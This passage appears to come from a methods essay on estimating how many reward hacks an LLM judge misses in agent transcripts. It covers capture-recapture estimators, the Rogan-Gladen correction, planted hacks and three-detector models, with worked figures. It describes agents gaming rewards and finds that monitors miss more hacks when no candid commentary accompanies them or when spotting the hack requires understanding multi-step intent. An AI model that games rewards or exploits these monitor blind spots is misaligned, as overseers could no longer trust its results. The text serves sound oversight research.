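The n1 cases from the first search are already known. Each case it missed has a chance ψ of being in the sample, so dividing the number of new cases found in the sample by ψ estimates how many the first search missed. The evaluator sets this chance here, but would have to estimate it from the overlap when using Lincoln-Petersen. Lyles and colleagues show that the result is unbiased without assumptions about why the first search found some cases and missed others.

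The guarantee has four conditions. The first search must close before anyone learns who is in the sample, staff must record both positive and negative results, almost nobody in the sample may refuse the test, and the test must make no errors. A study of stored transcripts can meet the first three, although a reviewer who skips the longest transcripts breaks the third, because a skipped transcript counts as a refusal. The fourth requires a reviewer who recognises every hack and never flags an honest run.

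*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of the design with an error-free second search. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimates in a population of 1,000 with 100 cases.

| Share of the population in the sample | Random sample alone | Chapman | Anchor estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
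| 10% | 28.7 | 42.0 | 22.6 |
| 25% | 16.3 | 23.1 | 12.9 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

The anchor estimator did best throughout. Chapman's formula did worse than scaling up the sample alone, because the first search found under 40% of the cases and so few cases appeared in both the search and the sample. The judge in the running example has a recall of 67%, so including its results improves the estimate more. With a perfect reviewer and 200 transcripts, the standard errors would be 18 for the sample alone, 12 for Chapman's formula and 11 for the anchor estimator.

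Doerfler and colleagues also returned to the breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta, this time using hospital reports that registrars had checked. Of the recurrences found, 52 were only in the hospital reports, 19 were only in the random sample, and 12 were in both. Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 159 recurrences, with an interval of 120 to 263. The anchor estimator gives 161.5, with an interval of 130 to 204.

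Even here the fourth condition is doubtful. For three patients, the first review confirmed a recurrence but the review for the random sample found none, although both followed the same protocol. Doerfler and colleagues count all three as having had no recurrence.

### If the reviewer misses hacks

A reviewer's misses affect the two formulas differently. Let r1 be the reviewer's recall on hacks that the judge found, and r0 their recall on hacks that the judge missed. With no false flags, the average estimates are about

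Lincoln-Petersen: n1 + (r0 / r1) × (N − n1)

Anchor estimator: n1 + r0 × (N − n1)

Lincoln-Petersen is correct if the two recalls are equal, even if both are low, whereas the anchor estimator is correct only if r0 is 100%. The table applies both formulas to the running example, where the true total is 90.

| Reviewer | Lincoln-Petersen | Anchor estimator | Random sample alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every hack | 90 | 90 | 90 |
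| Finds half of the hacks, whether or not the judge found them | 90 | 75 | 45 |
| Finds 60% of the judge's hacks and 30% of the others | 75 | 69 | 45 |

The sample can partly test whether the reviewer is error-free. It contains about 12 of the judge's confirmed cases, and the evaluator can count how many of them the reviewer also found. If the reviewer found only 6, the reviewer is clearly not error-free and the anchor estimate of 75 will be too low. If the reviewer found all 12, the anchor estimator is more reasonable, but the reviewer's recall could still be about 76%. The check also measures only r1, the reviewer's recall on hacks the judge caught, and the hacks the judge missed may be harder for the reviewer too.

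*Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the anchor design to imperfect tests by using the test-kit manufacturers' error rates. If the evaluator knew that the reviewer recognises half of all hacks, the same method would change the estimate from 60 + 3 / 0.2 = 75 to 60 + 3 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 90. But human reviewers have no published error rates, so the 50% would have to be estimated. Estimating it from the judge's 12 cases also gives 90, but this is the Lincoln-Petersen method again and still assumes that r0 equals r1.

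### Auditing transcripts that the judge did not flag

An evaluator can also have a person search only the transcripts outside the judge's confirmed cases. In the running example, there are 940 of these, and 30 contain hacks. The reviewer who recognises half of all hacks would find 15 of the 30 by reading all 940. Adding those to the judge's 60 gives 75, which is 15 below the true total of 90. Reading a random 200 of the 940 would give the same estimate on average, because the reviewer would find about 3 hacks and the evaluator would multiply that count by 4.7 (940/200).

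This audit is similar to an anchor stream, for which Lyles and colleagues allow the random sample to exclude people already tested in the first search. If the reviewer is perfect, this exclusion makes the estimate slightly more precise for the same amount of reading. But the sample no longer includes hacks that the judge found, so there is no overlap from which to estimate how many hacks the reviewer misses. The reviewer may also read less carefully if they know that the judge has passed every transcript. Mixing in a few of the judge's confirmed cases, without saying which they are, would help with both problems.

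An audit works best when hacks are easy to confirm from the records and the judge is already good. If a near-perfect reviewer reads 200 unflagged transcripts and finds nothing, the 95% upper limit on the share with hacks is about 1.5%, or 14 of the 940. That may be enough to show that the judge misses few cases. If the reviewer recognises only half of the hacks, the limit doubles to about 28 transcripts.

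### Correcting the judge's rate

The Rogan-Gladen estimator needs no second search of the transcripts, only error rates measured on a separate set with known labels, called a calibration set:

rate of hacking = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for LLM judges. Suppose the judge in the running example also flags 2% of honest runs, which adds 18 false flags to its 60 true ones. It then flags 7.8% of the transcripts, and the corrected rate is (7.8% − 2%) / (66.7% − 2%), or about 9%. This gives an estimate of about 90 hacks without adjudicating any of the 78 flags.

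The result depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the measured rate had been 3%, the estimate would be 75, and at 1% it would be 104. Measuring a rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 honest transcripts, and measuring recall requires enough known hacks too. With small calibration sets, the corrected figures can be impossible or too imprecise to use. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only 3 labelled examples of invented titles for one film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled answers for each of two conditions, and the corrected difference could be anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points.

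More labels don't help if the error rates differ between the calibration set and the new transcripts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judge quality as recall minus the false positive rate, counting correct answers as positives. On biology questions, a judge based on Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models can then lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which is better. An error in the rates also distorts the estimate more when judge quality is low, because the formula divides by that quality.

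*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. None of those pairs came from two human reviewers, but the paper applies the same error rates to such pairs, which it calls "a plausible but untested assumption".

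A judge's recall on one agent's reward hacks could easily differ from its recall on another's. Zhang and colleagues found that the judge for their ordering agent was better at catching problems visible in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, than problems that developed over several turns, such as losing track of the customer's cart. Such a judge would have lower recall on an agent whose hacks take many steps, and a calibration set from an earlier agent with shorter hacks would overstate that recall.

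Drawing the calibration transcripts at random from the set under study removes the transfer problem, but a person then has to read a random sample, and that same work can provide an anchor stream or second-detector estimate. Rogan-Gladen is most useful for routine monitoring, where the same judge scores thousands of new transcripts each week from the same agent on similar tasks. The evaluator should still label a fresh sample from time to time, and always when the agent changes.

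### Planting known hacks

Planted hacks are the closest equivalent to marked fish. The evaluator adds transcripts with known hacks to the set, runs the judge on everything, and counts how many of the planted hacks it finds. If the judge finds 40 of 60 planted hacks, its recall is about 67%. If it also finds 60 real hacks, the estimated total of real hacks is 60 × 60 / 40 = 90. The standard error is about 11, similar to that of an anchor stream with 200 transcripts. Nobody has to search the real transcripts a second time, but someone still has to check whether the judge's flags are correct.

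The planted hacks must be as hard to find as the real ones. If they were easier and the judge found 48 of the 60 planted hacks, the estimate would fall to 75. The difference could be larger if the planted transcripts include candid commentary and the real ones don't. Bercovich and colleagues measured a recall of 82% with the agent's commentary and 44% without it. With those recalls, the estimate would be about 54% of the true number.

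Realistic examples take work to produce. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write coding transcripts covering 54 types of hack. Three software engineers then checked the transcripts and rejected about a fifth. The final set, TRACE, has 517 transcripts, 249 of them without a hack.

In tests on TRACE, detection depended on how the transcripts were presented as well as on the hack itself. GPT-5.2's average F1 was 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it compared several. F1 reflects false flags as well as misses, so it can't stand in for recall. Models had more trouble detecting hacks when this required understanding what the code was for than when the hack was visible in the code's form. They did better when a larger share of the transcripts in a group were honest.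 If a judge compares transcripts in groups, adding many planted hacks could therefore lower the recall that the evaluator is trying to measure.

Planting is a good choice when the likely exploits are known but no reviewer can reliably find them, or when real hacks are very rare. If only 5 of 1,000 transcripts contain a hack, a random sample of 200 will include one of them on average, and two detectors will have very few finds in common. The evaluator can still plant 60 hacks and get a good measure of recall, though an estimate based on three or four real finds will still be rough. Planting can't measure recall on exploits that nobody has thought of.

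Two full searches are most useful relative to these methods when no reviewer finds nearly every hack, error rates from elsewhere don't apply, and the detectors work differently enough that a range of odds ratios is believable. If a careful person can recognise nearly every hack in the transcripts they read, a random sample with the anchor estimator takes less work and needs weaker assumptions.

### What a third detector adds

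With three detectors, each case can fall into one of eight cells, and only the cell for cases that all three missed is hidden. Epidemiologists use the extra counts to allow for dependence between sources. *Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in Tuscany Region, Italy, 2016–2017* does this with a log-linear model of three sources that includes a term for the dependence between each pair, and adjusts for year, place, age and sex. When a model of this kind includes all three pairs and no other adjustments, the estimate has a simple form:

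missed by all = (all three × judge only × reviewer only × third only) / (judge and reviewer only × judge and third only × reviewer and third only)

In the example with 60 blatant and 40 subtle hacks, suppose the third detector finds 90% of the blatant hacks and 10% of the subtle ones. On average, all three detectors find the same 43.8 hacks. The three possible pairs find another 5.6, 5.6 and 5.2 that the remaining detector misses, and the judge, the reviewer and the third detector each find 7.0, 3.4 and 3.4 alone. The formula estimates that all three missed 22 hacks, and the true number is 26. The estimated total is 96, much closer to the true 100 than the 73 from two detectors.

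The third detector reduces bias but makes the estimate less precise. Log intervals calculated from these counts are 71 to 82 for two detectors and 76 to 291 for three. Only the three-detector interval contains the true total, but it may be too wide to be useful. An evaluator would need several times as many hacks for the third detector to give both a smaller bias and a useful interval.

The formula also assumes that the odds ratio between the judge and the reviewer is the same for cases the third detector found as for those it missed. It uses all seven observed counts, so none are left to test this assumption. If the set contained another 20 hacks that all three detectors classify as normal behaviour, the counts and the estimate of 96 would stay the same while the true total rose to 120. A second LLM judge is particularly likely to miss the same hacks as the first, because Kohli found that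 different models make similar errors.

A third detector can be more useful when combined with a random sample. Ge and colleagues treat all the detectors except the random sample as one, which counts a case as found if any of them found it. These detectors can depend on one another in any way, because only the random sample has to be independent. Suppose that in the running example the judge alone finds 60 of the 90 hacks, and the judge and a rule-based check together find 75. If a perfect reviewer reads 200 transcripts, adding the rule-based check lowers the standard error of the anchor estimate from 11 to about 8, because fewer hacks are left to estimate. Without the check, the same improvement would take a sample of about 330 transcripts.
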